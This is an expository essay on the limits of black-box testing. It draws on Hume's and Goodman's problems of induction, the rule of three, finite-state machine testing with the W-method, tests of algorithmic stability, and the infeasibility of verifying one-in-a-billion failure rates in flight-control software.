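# What finite testing can show about an automated system

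## Why finitely many tests do not settle how a system works

In black-box testing, an auditor chooses or observes a system's inputs and sees its outputs, but cannot look inside. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the code, the parameters or the internal activity. Engineers, regulators and researchers use black-box tests on car engines, aircraft software, hiring programs and language models, sometimes because the maker keeps the internals secret and sometimes because nobody understands them well.

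Every such audit is finite, and the input space, the set of all inputs the system could receive, is usually far larger than the set anyone has time to try. Untested regions are the parts of that space from which the auditor drew no tests, or almost none. To conclude anything about them, the auditor needs a bridging assumption, a statement that extends a conclusion from tested inputs to untested ones. Examples are "Real inputs will arrive with the same probabilities as my tests" and "The program ignores the applicant's name." Philosophers questioned this kind of inference long before there were programs to audit.

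### Counting the behaviours that remain

An auditor is testing a hypothetical program that screens loan applications. The form has 20 yes/no fields, and the program answers yes or no. We assume that the program has no memory or randomness, so the same entries always get the same answer, and that the auditor can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Twenty yes/no fields make 2^20 = 1,048,576 different forms. A behaviour is a complete list of answers, one for each form. There are 2^1,048,576 possible behaviours, a number with 315,653 digits. The auditor tries 1,000 different forms, and the program gets all of them right. Each test rules out half of the remaining behaviours, so 2^1,047,576 are left, a number with 315,352 digits.

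The tests ruled out all but one in every 2^1,000 possible behaviours. But for any form the auditor has not tried, exactly half of the remaining behaviours give the wrong answer, because they come in pairs that differ only on that form. Another thousand tests on other forms would still leave half of the remaining behaviours wrong on this one. Only testing the form itself would change that. Only one of the remaining behaviours is right on every form.

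Tests can sometimes settle all of a machine's behaviour if the auditor knows something else about it, such as a limit on its number of internal states. Without such knowledge, 1,000 results do not logically determine the next answer. Counting the behaviours that fit those results does not show that the next answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, because there is so far no reason to think those behaviours are equally probable.

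### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about unexamined cases from examined ones. For example, people expect a loaf of bread to nourish them tomorrow because one with the same look and feel nourished them yesterday. Hume granted that experience gives certain information about "those precise objects only, and that precise period of time". Applying it to other loaves requires a further premise, that similar things will go on behaving similarly. Hume found that we can't prove this premise by logic, because there is no contradiction in a loaf that looks the same and fails to nourish. He found that we can't prove it from experience either, because any argument that the future will resemble the past because it has done so until now already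 assumes the premise.

An auditor who says that programs with clean test records have always turned out fine is in the same position, because those earlier programs are one more finite set of observations. Hume also noted that the hidden nature of a thing may change while its appearance stays the same, as routinely happens when software suppliers replace the program behind an unchanged screen. He wrote that he was quite satisfied with inferences from past experience when he had to act, but he wanted to know what they rested on.

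Two centuries later the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, showed that the problem remains even for someone who accepts that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. If t is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after t. No emerald has to change colour for the second claim to be true, because the blue ones would be those that nobody had examined before t.

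The same problem arises with the loan program, because "right on every form" and "right on the 1,000 tested forms, wrong on all the rest" both agree with every result the auditor has. The second description looks contrived, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it except that it is unfamiliar. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) would need to mention t to define "green". Goodman's answer was that people should make predictions using words they have used in past predictions, which he called entrenched. This may work for colours, but it helps less with a new kind of software that has no history of predictions.

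Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, doubt that it is safe to favor the simpler hypothesis, as most people would. They describe this preference, Occam's razor, as a cornerstone assumption of the mathematical theory of machine learning. One of their examples is a program that seemed to pick out criminals from portrait photographs with high accuracy. Critics found that it was sorting the faces by whether they frowned. "Detects criminals" and "detects frowns" both fit the photographs in the data, but they predict different results for a smiling criminal.

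Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, argues against the idea of a neutral measure of simplicity. A common formal measure is the length of a hypothesis's shortest description in some language. Muhlstein proves that for any finite set of hypotheses consistent with the data, one can choose a language that ranks them by simplicity in any order. He accepts that a learner who sticks to one language will reach the truth given enough data, but that guarantee is of little use to an auditor who stops after 1,000 tests. His result probably matters less in practice than it seems to, because programmers work in particular languages and don't choose them to make a given hypothesis look simple. Even so, in any of those languages, a single line of code can make an exception for one form out of a million.

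### No free lunch, and a reply

An auditor who predicts untested answers from tested ones is doing what a machine-learning algorithm does with its training data. In the 1990s the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which apply to all such algorithms. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl and 2^8 = 256 ways of dividing them into tasty and not tasty. Someone who has tasted six of the eight kinds is left with four possibilities for the other two. Any rule for guessing is right about both kinds in one of these possibilities, right about one kind in two of them, and wrong about both in the last. Averaged over the four possibilities, the error is one half for every rule,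 even one that always predicts the reverse of what the evidence suggests. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent, on average.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the averaging because it gives every possibility the same weight. They cite earlier work showing that this amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. An auditor of the loan program who gives equal probability to all the surviving behaviours must expect about 523,800 wrong answers among the 1,047,576 untested forms, give or take a thousand or so. After half a million further successes, this auditor would still put the chance of an error on the next form at one half. Wolpert replied to such complaints that users of an algorithm must show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he must justify the equal weights and has not done so. That seems right, but although it removes one argument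 that testing is hopeless, it does not give the auditor grounds for confidence.

They do keep a weaker theorem. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Their way of living with this is to notice that many standard methods do not work from data alone. The user also supplies a model, a limited set of hypotheses to choose from. A method called empirical risk minimisation picks the hypothesis in the set that made the fewest errors on the data. On average, its error rate on new data exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the set by at most

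√(ln(number of hypotheses) / 2n)

where n is the number of examples. With a million hypotheses and 3,000 examples, the excess is at most 4.8 percentage points. If the user lets in all 2^1,048,576 behaviours of the loan program, the formula gives about 11, which is no limit at all on an error rate that cannot go above 1. So the guarantee depends on what the user was willing to exclude. Within those limits it is a real guarantee, and it separates good methods from bad ones: a method that picks the hypothesis with the most errors will provably close in on the worst member of the set.

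But the user needs a reason to believe that the set contains a good hypothesis, and the proof requires that all examples, old and new, come independently from one unchanging source. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that any reason for these assumptions will rest on earlier observations, which rest on further assumptions, and that this chain eventually leads back to Hume's problem. But they draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober's point that Hume committed a fallacy when he moved from "every such inference needs some assumption" to "there is one assumption that every such inference needs", namely that nature is uniform. This matters for audits because an auditor can often test whether a particular batch of loan forms resembles last month's applications, even though nobody can test whether nature is uniform.

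### What random sampling adds

Random sampling is a bridging assumption of this local kind, and it has the attraction that it requires no list of hypotheses about the program. The operational profile is the set of probabilities with which different inputs occur in real use. The failure rate, p, is the probability that the program gets a single input wrong when that input comes from a stated profile. (For cars and aircraft, engineers usually state it per mile or per hour.) Suppose that the auditor draws test forms independently from the operational profile. The program then gets through one test with probability 1 − p, and through n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor asks which failure rate would make a clean run a 5% event:

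(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that if n independent random tests show no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

After 1,000 clean tests the bound is 0.3%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. A bound of one in a billion takes about three billion clean tests. If all 1,048,576 forms are equally likely in use, the program could get up to about 1,049 of them wrong and still be within the 0.1% bound.

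Passing 3,000 random tests can support a limit on a program's error rate even though half of the behaviours that fit the results are wrong on each untested form. Both claims are correct because different things vary in them. In the counting argument, the tested forms are fixed and the behaviour varies over everything that fits them, and nearly all of these behaviours are wrong on roughly half of the untested forms. In the rule of three, the program is fixed before the audit begins, and only the draw of test forms is random. A program that is wrong on half of all forms has a 1 in 2^3,000 chance of passing 3,000 random tests. There are so many such behaviours that vast numbers of them fit any given set of results, but each would almost certainly have failed if it had been the real one.

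Random drawing also greatly weakens the grue version. Nobody can specify "right on the tested forms, wrong on all the rest" until the forms have been drawn, so a programmer who wanted to build that program in advance would have had to guess which forms the auditor would pick. Muhlstein's essay contains a proof that someone who has already seen the data can always find a hypothesis that fits it and yields any chosen prediction, which is a good reason to distrust hypotheses found this way.

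The protection fails if something in the input separates tests from real use. Suppose one of the 20 fields happens to be "yes" on every form the auditor submits and "no" on every real application. The auditor then never tests any of the 524,288 possible forms with a "no" in that field, and testing more forms with a "yes" cannot show how the system handles those with a "no".

The 0.1% bound applies to future draws from the profile, not to any particular input. An applicant whose form the auditor has not tested cannot learn from the bound whether the program will treat that form correctly.

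The bound also applies only to one operational profile. When some forms are much rarer than others, half of all forms may together make up less than 0.1% of real applications, and the program could get every one of those 524,288 forms wrong without exceeding the bound. These errors do limited harm while the forms stay rare, but they can become a serious problem under distribution shift, a difference between the probabilities of inputs under test and in use. For example, a program that fails on every form from a group that makes up 0.01% of the test draws has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If the lender later advertises to that group and the group's share of applications rises to 10%, the failure rate rises to at least 10%.

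### Confidence bounds and priors

The 95% confidence level means that the procedure gives a correct bound in at least 95% of repetitions. It is not the probability that this particular program fails on fewer than 0.1% of inputs. Suppose all of a supplier's programs have a failure rate of 0.2%. About one in 400 of them will pass 3,000 random tests without a failure, and the auditor will report a bound of 0.1% for each. Those reports will all be wrong, but the procedure still meets its 95% confidence level because it gives a wrong bound in far fewer than 5% of the audits.

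To get a probability for the program at hand, the auditor has to start with a prior, the probabilities assigned to the hypotheses before seeing any results. The classic example is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th century. If the prior treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after n tests without a failure the probability that the next one fails is 1/(n + 2). For 3,000 tests that is 1 in 3,002, or about 0.03%. Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far better for anyone who understands what makes it rise. White-box access can help an auditor in the same way, by showing how the program works.

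An auditor's conclusion from clean tests depends heavily on the choice of prior. The auditor could try to express ignorance by treating every failure rate as equally likely, or by treating every behaviour as equally likely. After 3,000 clean tests, the first prior gives a 1 in 3,002 chance of a wrong answer on the next form, and the second gives 1 in 2. Even under the first prior, the program is still unlikely to be right on every form. If every possible number of wrong forms, from none to all 1,048,576, is equally likely at the outset, 3,000 clean tests raise the probability that none are wrong from about one in a million to about 0.3%.

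### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2019) distinguishes highly probable claims from well-tested ones and thinks that science should aim for the well-tested ones. A claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it if it were false. Similarly, Mayo (2004) holds that a test's failure to detect an error is a good sign that the error is absent when the test would very probably have detected it if it were present. Mayo (2024) treats evidence as a matter of degree, so that there is evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a severe test.

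Cancer trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010 are an example of testing without severity. The researchers said their model could predict how a patient would respond to chemotherapy. A student warned that they had thrown out more than half of the original samples and kept the ones that fitted the model best. A model will do well on samples chosen that way whether it works or not. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the training data and the test data apart, the model's predictions were no better than chance.

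The severity of a test depends on the claim being tested, so the same results can provide a severe test of one claim and a weak test of another. The table gives the chance that 3,000 random tests would have exposed at least one fault in the loan program, if all forms are equally likely.

| Forms the program gets wrong | Chance that 3,000 random tests reveal a fault |
|---|---|
| 10,486 (1% of all forms) | Practically 100% |
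| 1,049 (0.1%) | 95% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.3% |

A clean run is thus strong evidence that the program is wrong on fewer than 1% of forms and good evidence for the 0.1% limit, but almost no evidence that the program is right on all of them. If only one form is bad, the auditor would have to test 95% of the input space, or about 996,000 forms, to have a 95% chance of finding it by random testing without repeats. An auditor who has some idea of where the fault might be can find it with far fewer tests by testing there. The tests had no chance of exposing a fault in a region the auditor never sampled, however many tests the program passed elsewhere.

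Many people, especially those who must decide whether to use the program, will still want a probability, and a severity assessment does not provide one. To assess severity, an auditor asks how likely these tests would have been to find a particular fault if the program had it, a question that can be answered without a prior.

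## A sealed machine with a known limit on its size

If a system is a finite-state machine and the auditor knows an upper limit on its number of states, a finite number of black-box tests can determine everything it will ever do. The auditor needs no operational profile and no prior.

A finite-state machine is always in one of a finite number of internal conditions, or states. Each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state, and both depend only on the current state and the input. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses a turnstile as an example. The turnstile has two states, and a visitor can either insert a coin or push the bar.

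| State | Coin | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Locked (at the start) | No response; unlocks | "Locked"; stays locked |
| Unlocked | No response; stays unlocked | "Free"; locks again behind the visitor |

Unlike the loan program, the turnstile has a memory, so a push produces a different output after a coin than before one. A test is therefore a sequence of inputs, such as coin, push, push, and even two kinds of input can form infinitely many sequences. The auditor has the table, which engineers call the specification, and a sealed turnstile that somebody claims to have built from it. The auditor wants to know whether the two are equivalent, meaning they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. Before each test, the auditor can reset the sealed turnstile to its starting state.

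### Moore's theorem and the combination lock

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore published "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines", which examines what an experimenter can learn about such machines from outside. He proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results, although a further experiment would tell the two apart.

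Suppose the longest test in a finite experiment has N inputs. A second machine can pass every test by copying the first for N inputs after each reset, then behaving differently on the next one. Counting the inputs requires only a finite number of extra states. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) shows that if the specification has n states, and the shortest test that no other test extends has s inputs, then some wrong machine with (s + 1) × n states passes every test. In the paper's example, a two-state specification has two tests, one of four inputs and one of three. Together they expose every wrong machine with at most two states. The formula gives a wrong machine with eight states that passes both tests, though four states are enough.

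Moore also described machines that work like combination locks, which show how bad the problem can get. Suppose a lock has ten keys, one for each digit, and a secret six-digit code. After a reset, it counts the correct digits entered. The sixth correct digit opens it, and any wrong digit keeps it shut until the next reset. The lock needs only seven states, one for each count from zero to five and one for "wrong digit entered". A dummy lock that never opens needs one state.

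Each test can try only one code, because only the first six digits after a reset matter. The real lock and the dummy therefore behave identically on 999,999 of the million codes. An auditor who tries 1,000 different codes has a 0.1% chance of finding the right one. A secret sequence of k inputs is one of |X|^k possible sequences, where |X| is the number of different inputs. A language model whose behaviour depends on a rare condition is hard to test for the same reason.

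Trying every six-digit code would not settle the matter either if the code could be longer. But suppose the auditor knows that the lock has at most seven states. The shortest route to any state passes through a new state at each step, so six inputs are enough to reach every state, and a seventh is enough to try every key there. If the lock can open at all, some sequence of seven digits opens it. If all ten million of these sequences fail, the auditor has proved that the lock never opens.

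### The W-method

M. P. Vasilevskii, in the Soviet journal *Kibernetika* in 1973, and Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, independently found a systematic way to use such a limit. It is now called the W-method and has three steps. Suppose the auditor knows that the sealed turnstile has at most two states, the same number as the specification.

1. Reach every state. The turnstile starts locked, and a coin unlocks it.
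2. Try every input in every state. This gives the sequences coin; push; coin, coin; and coin, push.
3. Tell the resulting states apart. The auditor follows each sequence with inputs to which the states of the specification respond differently. For the turnstile a single push will do, because it gets "locked" in one state and "free" in the other.

Some of the resulting sequences are the beginnings of others, so the auditor can leave them out. Three tests remain.

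| Test | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Push, push | "Locked", "locked" |
| Coin, coin, push | Nothing, nothing, "free" |
| Coin, push, push | Nothing, "free", "locked" |

Suppose the sealed turnstile gives all eight outputs correctly. A push produces "locked" at the start and "free" after a coin, so the turnstile must be in different states at those two moments. It has at most two states, so these are the only ones, and the output of a push always shows which state it was in when pushed.

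The auditor can now work out which state each input leads to. After a push at the start, another push gets "locked", so the first push left the turnstile in its starting state. After two coins, a push gets "free", so the second coin did not change the state. After a coin and a push, another push gets "locked", so the turnstile has returned to its starting state. The auditor now knows the output and the next state for both inputs in both states, and they all match the specification, so the turnstile will agree with the specification on input sequences of any length.

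The third step is easy to underrate. Chow noted that testers commonly tried to exercise every transition (every move from one state to the next) at least once. This catches wrong outputs, but it can miss a transition that gives the right output and then leads to the wrong state. For example, a turnstile that fails to lock again behind a paying visitor still gives four correct outputs to push, coin, coin, push. That test uses every transition in the specification, but it would take one more push to reveal the fault.

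The proof depends on the limit of two states. A turnstile that unlocks after two failed pushes passes all three tests, even though a third push lets the visitor through for free. It has three states: locked, locked after one failed push, and unlocked.

To allow for extra states, the auditor makes the second step longer. If the sealed machine has at most m states and the specification has n, the auditor follows each route from the first step with every sequence of up to m − n + 1 inputs, and then adds the inputs that tell states apart. This is long enough because, once the tests have shown that the first-step routes lead to n different states, at most m − n others can exist. Reaching any of them takes at most m − n further inputs, and trying each input there takes one more. Chow proved that a machine that passes all these tests is equivalent to the specification. For the turnstile with m =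 3, the method gives six tests, including push, push, push.

A narrower claim can take fewer tests to prove. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) gives an example in which the specification has three states and the machine has at most three. Four tests are enough to prove that the machine meets one particular requirement, and it passes them. A fifth test, from the set for full equivalence, shows that the machine differs from the specification. The machine can differ and still meet the requirement because the requirement leaves some of its behaviour open.

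### How the cost grows

Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, give the cost of the W-method as of the order of

n² × |X|^(m − n + 1)

test sequences. The factor n² arises because there are n states to reach and up to n − 1 sequences for telling them apart. The other factor counts the arbitrary inputs in between. The formula shows how fast the cost grows, and it is not an exact count. It gives 8 for the turnstile with m = 2 and 16 with m = 3, but after removing overlaps the auditor needs only 3 and 6.

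The table applies the formula to a specification with 10 states and 4 inputs, and assumes that each test takes one second.

| Most states the machine could have (m) | Test sequences | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 7 minutes |
| 12 | 6,400 | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 15 | 409,600 | 5 days |
| 20 | 419,430,400 | 13 years |
| 30 | 440 trillion | 14 million years |

Each extra state multiplies the amount of testing by the number of inputs. Later methods often need far fewer tests in practice, but Larrauri and Bloem point out that none of them improves on the W-method in the worst case. No method can avoid this growth, because the machine might be a combination lock. Every possible code gives a different machine with the same small number of states, and an auditor who skips a code cannot rule out the machine that opens on it.

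### How an auditor could know the limit

The proof assumes that the machine has at most m states, and that limit has to come from somewhere other than the tests. Black-box tests can show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, because if the same inputs produce different outputs at two moments, the machine must have been in different states. But they cannot establish an upper limit. By Moore's theorem, any finite set of results also fits some machine that goes wrong later. For a large enough m, the W-method would have exposed any such machine with at most m states, so one that passes its tests must have more.

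The limit on size could come from the hardware. A device with b bits of memory has at most 2^b states, and an auditor may be able to find b on a data sheet. But this limit is far too high to be useful. Twenty bits allow more than a million states, and one kilobyte allows 2^8,192, a number with 2,467 digits. Vaandrager and Melse write that there is typically "no sensible way" to set a small limit for a black box, because every additional yes/no variable in the program may double the number of states. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) likewise describes the limit as hard to estimate in practice.

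The limit could also be somebody's estimate. Chow was checking designs whose states he knew against a correct version that nobody had yet written out as a machine. He used m for the number of states the correct version might have, and wrote that people would have to estimate m, usually from the design in front of them. His worked example was a four-state program that prints the comments in a text, and he guessed that the correct version had no more than four states. He also applied the method by hand to three larger systems, in computer graphics, process control and telephone switching.

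Finally, the maker could disclose the limit, or an inspector could work it out from the code. The audit would then no longer be purely black-box. In a conference tutorial, Peleska (2008) describes Chow's result as a proof of equivalence by "grey-box" testing.

Vaandrager and Melse suggest limiting how far away a faulty machine's extra states may be, rather than how many it may have, which they think is more realistic. The auditor assumes that every state lies within k inputs of one that the first-step routes reach. Vaandrager and Melse prove that the W-method's tests for k extra states also catch every wrong machine that meets this assumption, even if it has vastly more than k extra states. One of their examples is a model of the FreeBSD server for the internet protocol TCP, with 55 states and 13 inputs. Their result extends the coverage of tests for two extra states from machines with up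 to 57 states to machines with up to 9,309, as long as the extra states are within two inputs of those the first-step routes reach. By the formula above, these tests take on the order of 6.6 million sequences.

For the turnstile, the W-method needs six tests to expose every wrong machine with up to three states. Earlier researchers had published a set of five tests that does the same. Vaandrager and Melse constructed a five-state turnstile that passes all five but goes wrong on coin, push, coin, push. All its extra states are one input away from familiar ones, and the W-method's six tests include that sequence. Using five tests instead of six was therefore safe only if the limit of three states was right.

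Their assumption seems more plausible for accidental faults than for deliberate secrets. With k = 2, it excludes the six-digit lock, where five correct digits lead to a state five inputs from the start. Some evidence suggests that tests of this type are useful even when the assumed limit is wrong. Vaandrager and Melse cite experiments in which Felix Hübner and colleagues planted faults in the software of an airbag controller and a speed monitor. The W-method and a close relative detected more of these faults than random testing did, including faults that broke the assumed limit. It is not yet known how often real faulty systems satisfy the new assumption.

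For the proof to hold, the sealed machine must also respond in the same way every time it gets the same input in the same state, and it must not change during the tests. The auditor must know all of its inputs. If the turnstile has a hidden button, tests with coins and pushes cannot show what the button does.

### Testing whether a learning algorithm is stable

A learning algorithm is harder to test than a turnstile because it takes a whole data set as input and produces a model that makes predictions. A lender might use one to turn records of past loans into a model that estimates each new applicant's chance of repaying. An algorithm is stable if small changes in its training data rarely change its predictions much. Stability is desirable partly because stable algorithms tend to do about as well on new cases as on the cases they learned from.

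Luo and Barber (2024) define algorithmic stability in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* by comparing two models' predictions for a new case. One model is trained on n examples drawn at random from the same source as the new case, and the other on the same examples without the last. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-stable if the predictions differ by more than ε with probability at most δ. For example, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, leaving out one past loan shifts an applicant's estimated chance of repaying by more than five percentage points in at most 10% of cases.

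The auditor may run the algorithm on any data, real or invented, and examine the models it produces, but may not read its code. Luo and Barber require a test to be universally valid, meaning that it certifies an unstable algorithm at most, say, 5% of the time, whatever the algorithm and wherever the data come from. They then ask about the test's power, the probability that it certifies a stable algorithm.

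This is not difficult with plenty of data. The auditor splits the records into separate batches of n, trains the algorithm twice on each batch, with and without the last record, and counts the large differences. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, 29 batches without a large difference are enough when δ = 0.1. If n is 1,000, that takes about 29,000 records.

With less data, Luo and Barber prove upper limits on the power of any valid test. For an algorithm whose predictions never shift by more than ε, one of these limits is

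power ≤ 0.05 × (1 / (1 − δ − 1/n))^(N/n) / (1 − B/|X|)

Here N is the number of real applications the auditor has, with or without known outcomes, and B is the total number of examples the auditor can feed to the algorithm across all training runs. |X| now stands for the number of different possible application forms. The result applies as long as B is smaller than |X|.

The loan form has 1,048,576 possible sets of entries. If the auditor has 2,000 real applications and is limited to 100 training runs on 1,000 examples each, the power is at most about 7%. An auditor who ignored the algorithm and issued certificates at random 5% of the time would do almost as well. This limit disappears only when B reaches |X|, which would let the auditor train on every possible form at least once. Luo and Barber conclude that when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only universally valid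 way to certify stability. Even exhaustive search is impossible if the form asks for exact incomes or other quantities with infinitely many possible values.

The difficulty resembles the combination lock's. An algorithm could be stable on all data sets except those that contain one particular set of entries. If those entries appear in neither the auditor's real data nor the data the auditor invents, the algorithm will look stable, even if the entries are common enough among other applicants to make it unstable in use.

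The limits apply to tests that must work for every possible algorithm. An auditor who knows how the algorithm works may not need such a test. Mathematicians have used the definitions of some simple methods to prove that those methods are stable. One of these is the nearest-neighbours method, which bases each prediction on the most similar past cases. Many of the more complex algorithms now in use have no such proof.

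## Flight-control software and the one-in-a-billion failure rate

A digital flight-control program reads an aircraft's sensors and the pilot's controls ten or more times a second and works out how to move the control surfaces. A failure could bring the aircraft down, so failures must be extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) give the usual requirement for life-critical systems as a failure probability of 10^-7 to 10^-9 for a mission of one to ten hours. Most of their calculations use a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. If 10,000 aircraft each made one such flight a day, a program that just met this target would fail about once in 274 years.

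A flight-control program has far too many internal states for the W-method, so an auditor who wants to support the one-in-a-billion target with black-box tests has to rely on random sampling. Butler and Finelli calculated how long that would take.

### How long the tests would take

Software does not wear out as hardware does. Its faults are there from the start, and Butler and Finelli accept that in one sense a program is simply correct or incorrect. The randomness comes from the program's surroundings, which determine what inputs arrive and when. Their model gives every input the same probability p of causing a failure. If the program receives K inputs an hour, its probability of failing at least once in t hours is

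1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour flight has 360,000 inputs. For the failure probability of the whole flight to be at most one in a billion, the failure probability per input, p, must be no more than about 2.8 × 10^-15. The mean time to failure is then 10 hours divided by 10^-9, or about 10^10 hours.

The most direct test is to run copies of the system under realistic conditions and wait for a failure. The table gives the expected wait if the program exactly meets the target.

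| Copies on test | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Each copy must get its own inputs, because identical programs given the same inputs will fail together. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

Even these times are too short, because a single failure is weak evidence about the mean. Suppose the auditor wants to distinguish a program that meets the target from one that fails ten times as often, with a 5% chance of rejecting the good program and at most about a 2% chance of accepting the bad one. The auditor then has to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. A test with no failures would take just as long, because by the rule of three, a 95% confidence bound of 10^-10 failures per hour requires 3 ×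 10^10 failure-free hours.

### Extrapolating from the bugs already removed

Programmers find and fix bugs throughout development, and the program usually fails less often as a result. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends the curve to estimate how reliable the program is after the latest fix. The estimate depends on the assumption that the trend will continue.

Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an experiment that P. M. Nagel and J. A. Skrivan reported to NASA in 1982. For one of them, program A1, the probability of failure per input fell as follows:

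| Stage of debugging | Chance of failing on an input |
|---|---|
| After the first fix | 98% |
| After the second | 10.7% |
| After the third | 0.26% |
| After the fourth | 0.21% |
| After the fifth | 0.12% |
| After the sixth | 0.077% |

They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures. On that line, removing each further bug cuts the failure probability to about a quarter. Reaching 2.8 × 10^-15 would mean removing 23 bugs. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in 10^14 inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

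The estimate of 23 bugs for A1 is probably too low. Over the last four rows of the table, the failure probability fell by only about a third with each bug removed, and the final figure is nearly three times the value on the fitted line. If the slower trend continued, programmers would have to remove many more.

In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000), Bev Littlewood explains why debugging brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early. Those that remain are harder to find, and removing one improves the program less. In a study of large IBM systems, Edward Adams estimated that about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

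Growth models have another weakness, even for modest targets. A fix can introduce a new fault, and the record of earlier failures does not show whether the latest fix did so. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free operating time since the last fix. But an auditor who does that is no longer using a growth model and has to return to direct testing, which takes a long time.

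### Several versions of the same program

Engineers protect aircraft against hardware faults by installing several copies of a component, which are unlikely to all break at once. Copies of a program all contain the same bugs, so the equivalent for software is to have separate teams write different versions from one specification. The versions run side by side, and a voting component selects the majority answer.

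If three versions fail independently, each with probability p per input, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is about 3p². Suppose p is one in a million, a rate that tests can establish, and the system runs once a second. The probability of failure in an hour is then about 3 × 10^-12 × 3,600, or roughly 10^-8. Testing the versions separately could therefore support a claim of very high reliability, but only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli point out that without independence, the same three versions could give the system any failure probability from zero to about 1% per hour.

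John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and on average a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. If every version had failed at exactly that rate and independently of the others, two or more would have failed together on about 170 inputs. The actual number was much higher, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers' experiments gave the same result.

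Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, but Littlewood describes a subtler reason for joint failures. Even if the teams have nothing in common, their versions can fail together because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, every version has a 7% chance of failing on a hard input, and no version fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on 0.07% of inputs overall. If two versions failed independently at that rate, they would both fail on about one input in two million. Instead, they both fail on 0.01 × 0.07², or about one input in 20,000, which is a hundred times as often.

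These experiments used fairly unreliable programs, so their results might not carry over to very reliable ones. But testing whether very reliable programs fail independently would again take too long. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each have a 10^-5 chance of failing in an hour. If the versions failed independently, joint failures would occur at a rate of about 10^-10 per hour. If the true rate were 10^-7, a hundred years of testing would still have a better than 90% chance of showing no joint failure. Experiments of feasible length can therefore refute independence for ordinary programs, but they can't confirm it at the reliability an aircraft designer needs.

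Using several versions seems to improve reliability, and Littlewood accepts the experimental evidence for that. But we lack a way to know how large the improvement is in a particular system.

He also describes an arrangement that avoids part of the problem, in which a complex main system has a backup simple enough that engineers might be able to prove it free of faults. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, and, as a worst case, an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. If the backup's imperfection is independent of the main system's failures, the probability that both fail is 10^-4 × 10^-2 = 10^-6 per demand. That independence is more plausible than independence between the failures of two programs. But the 1% has to come from examining the backup's design, which requires white-box access, and 10^-6 is still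 far from 10^-9.

### Records of past use

A supplier may argue that years of customer use count as a program's long test, making it what engineers call "proven in use". *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) considers a client with records of about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system. By the usual arithmetic, 46 million failure-free hours would be enough for 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in ten million per hour.

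They think that "plugging in the numbers" this way generally does not work. The arithmetic requires the new inputs to have exactly the same probabilities as the old ones, and they insist that similar probabilities are not enough. For example, some critical programs have a maintenance mode in which they stop doing their normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches it on. The supplier's records of normal use will usually leave that combination out. If the new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the program will fail there, even though the two sets of inputs differ in only one respect.

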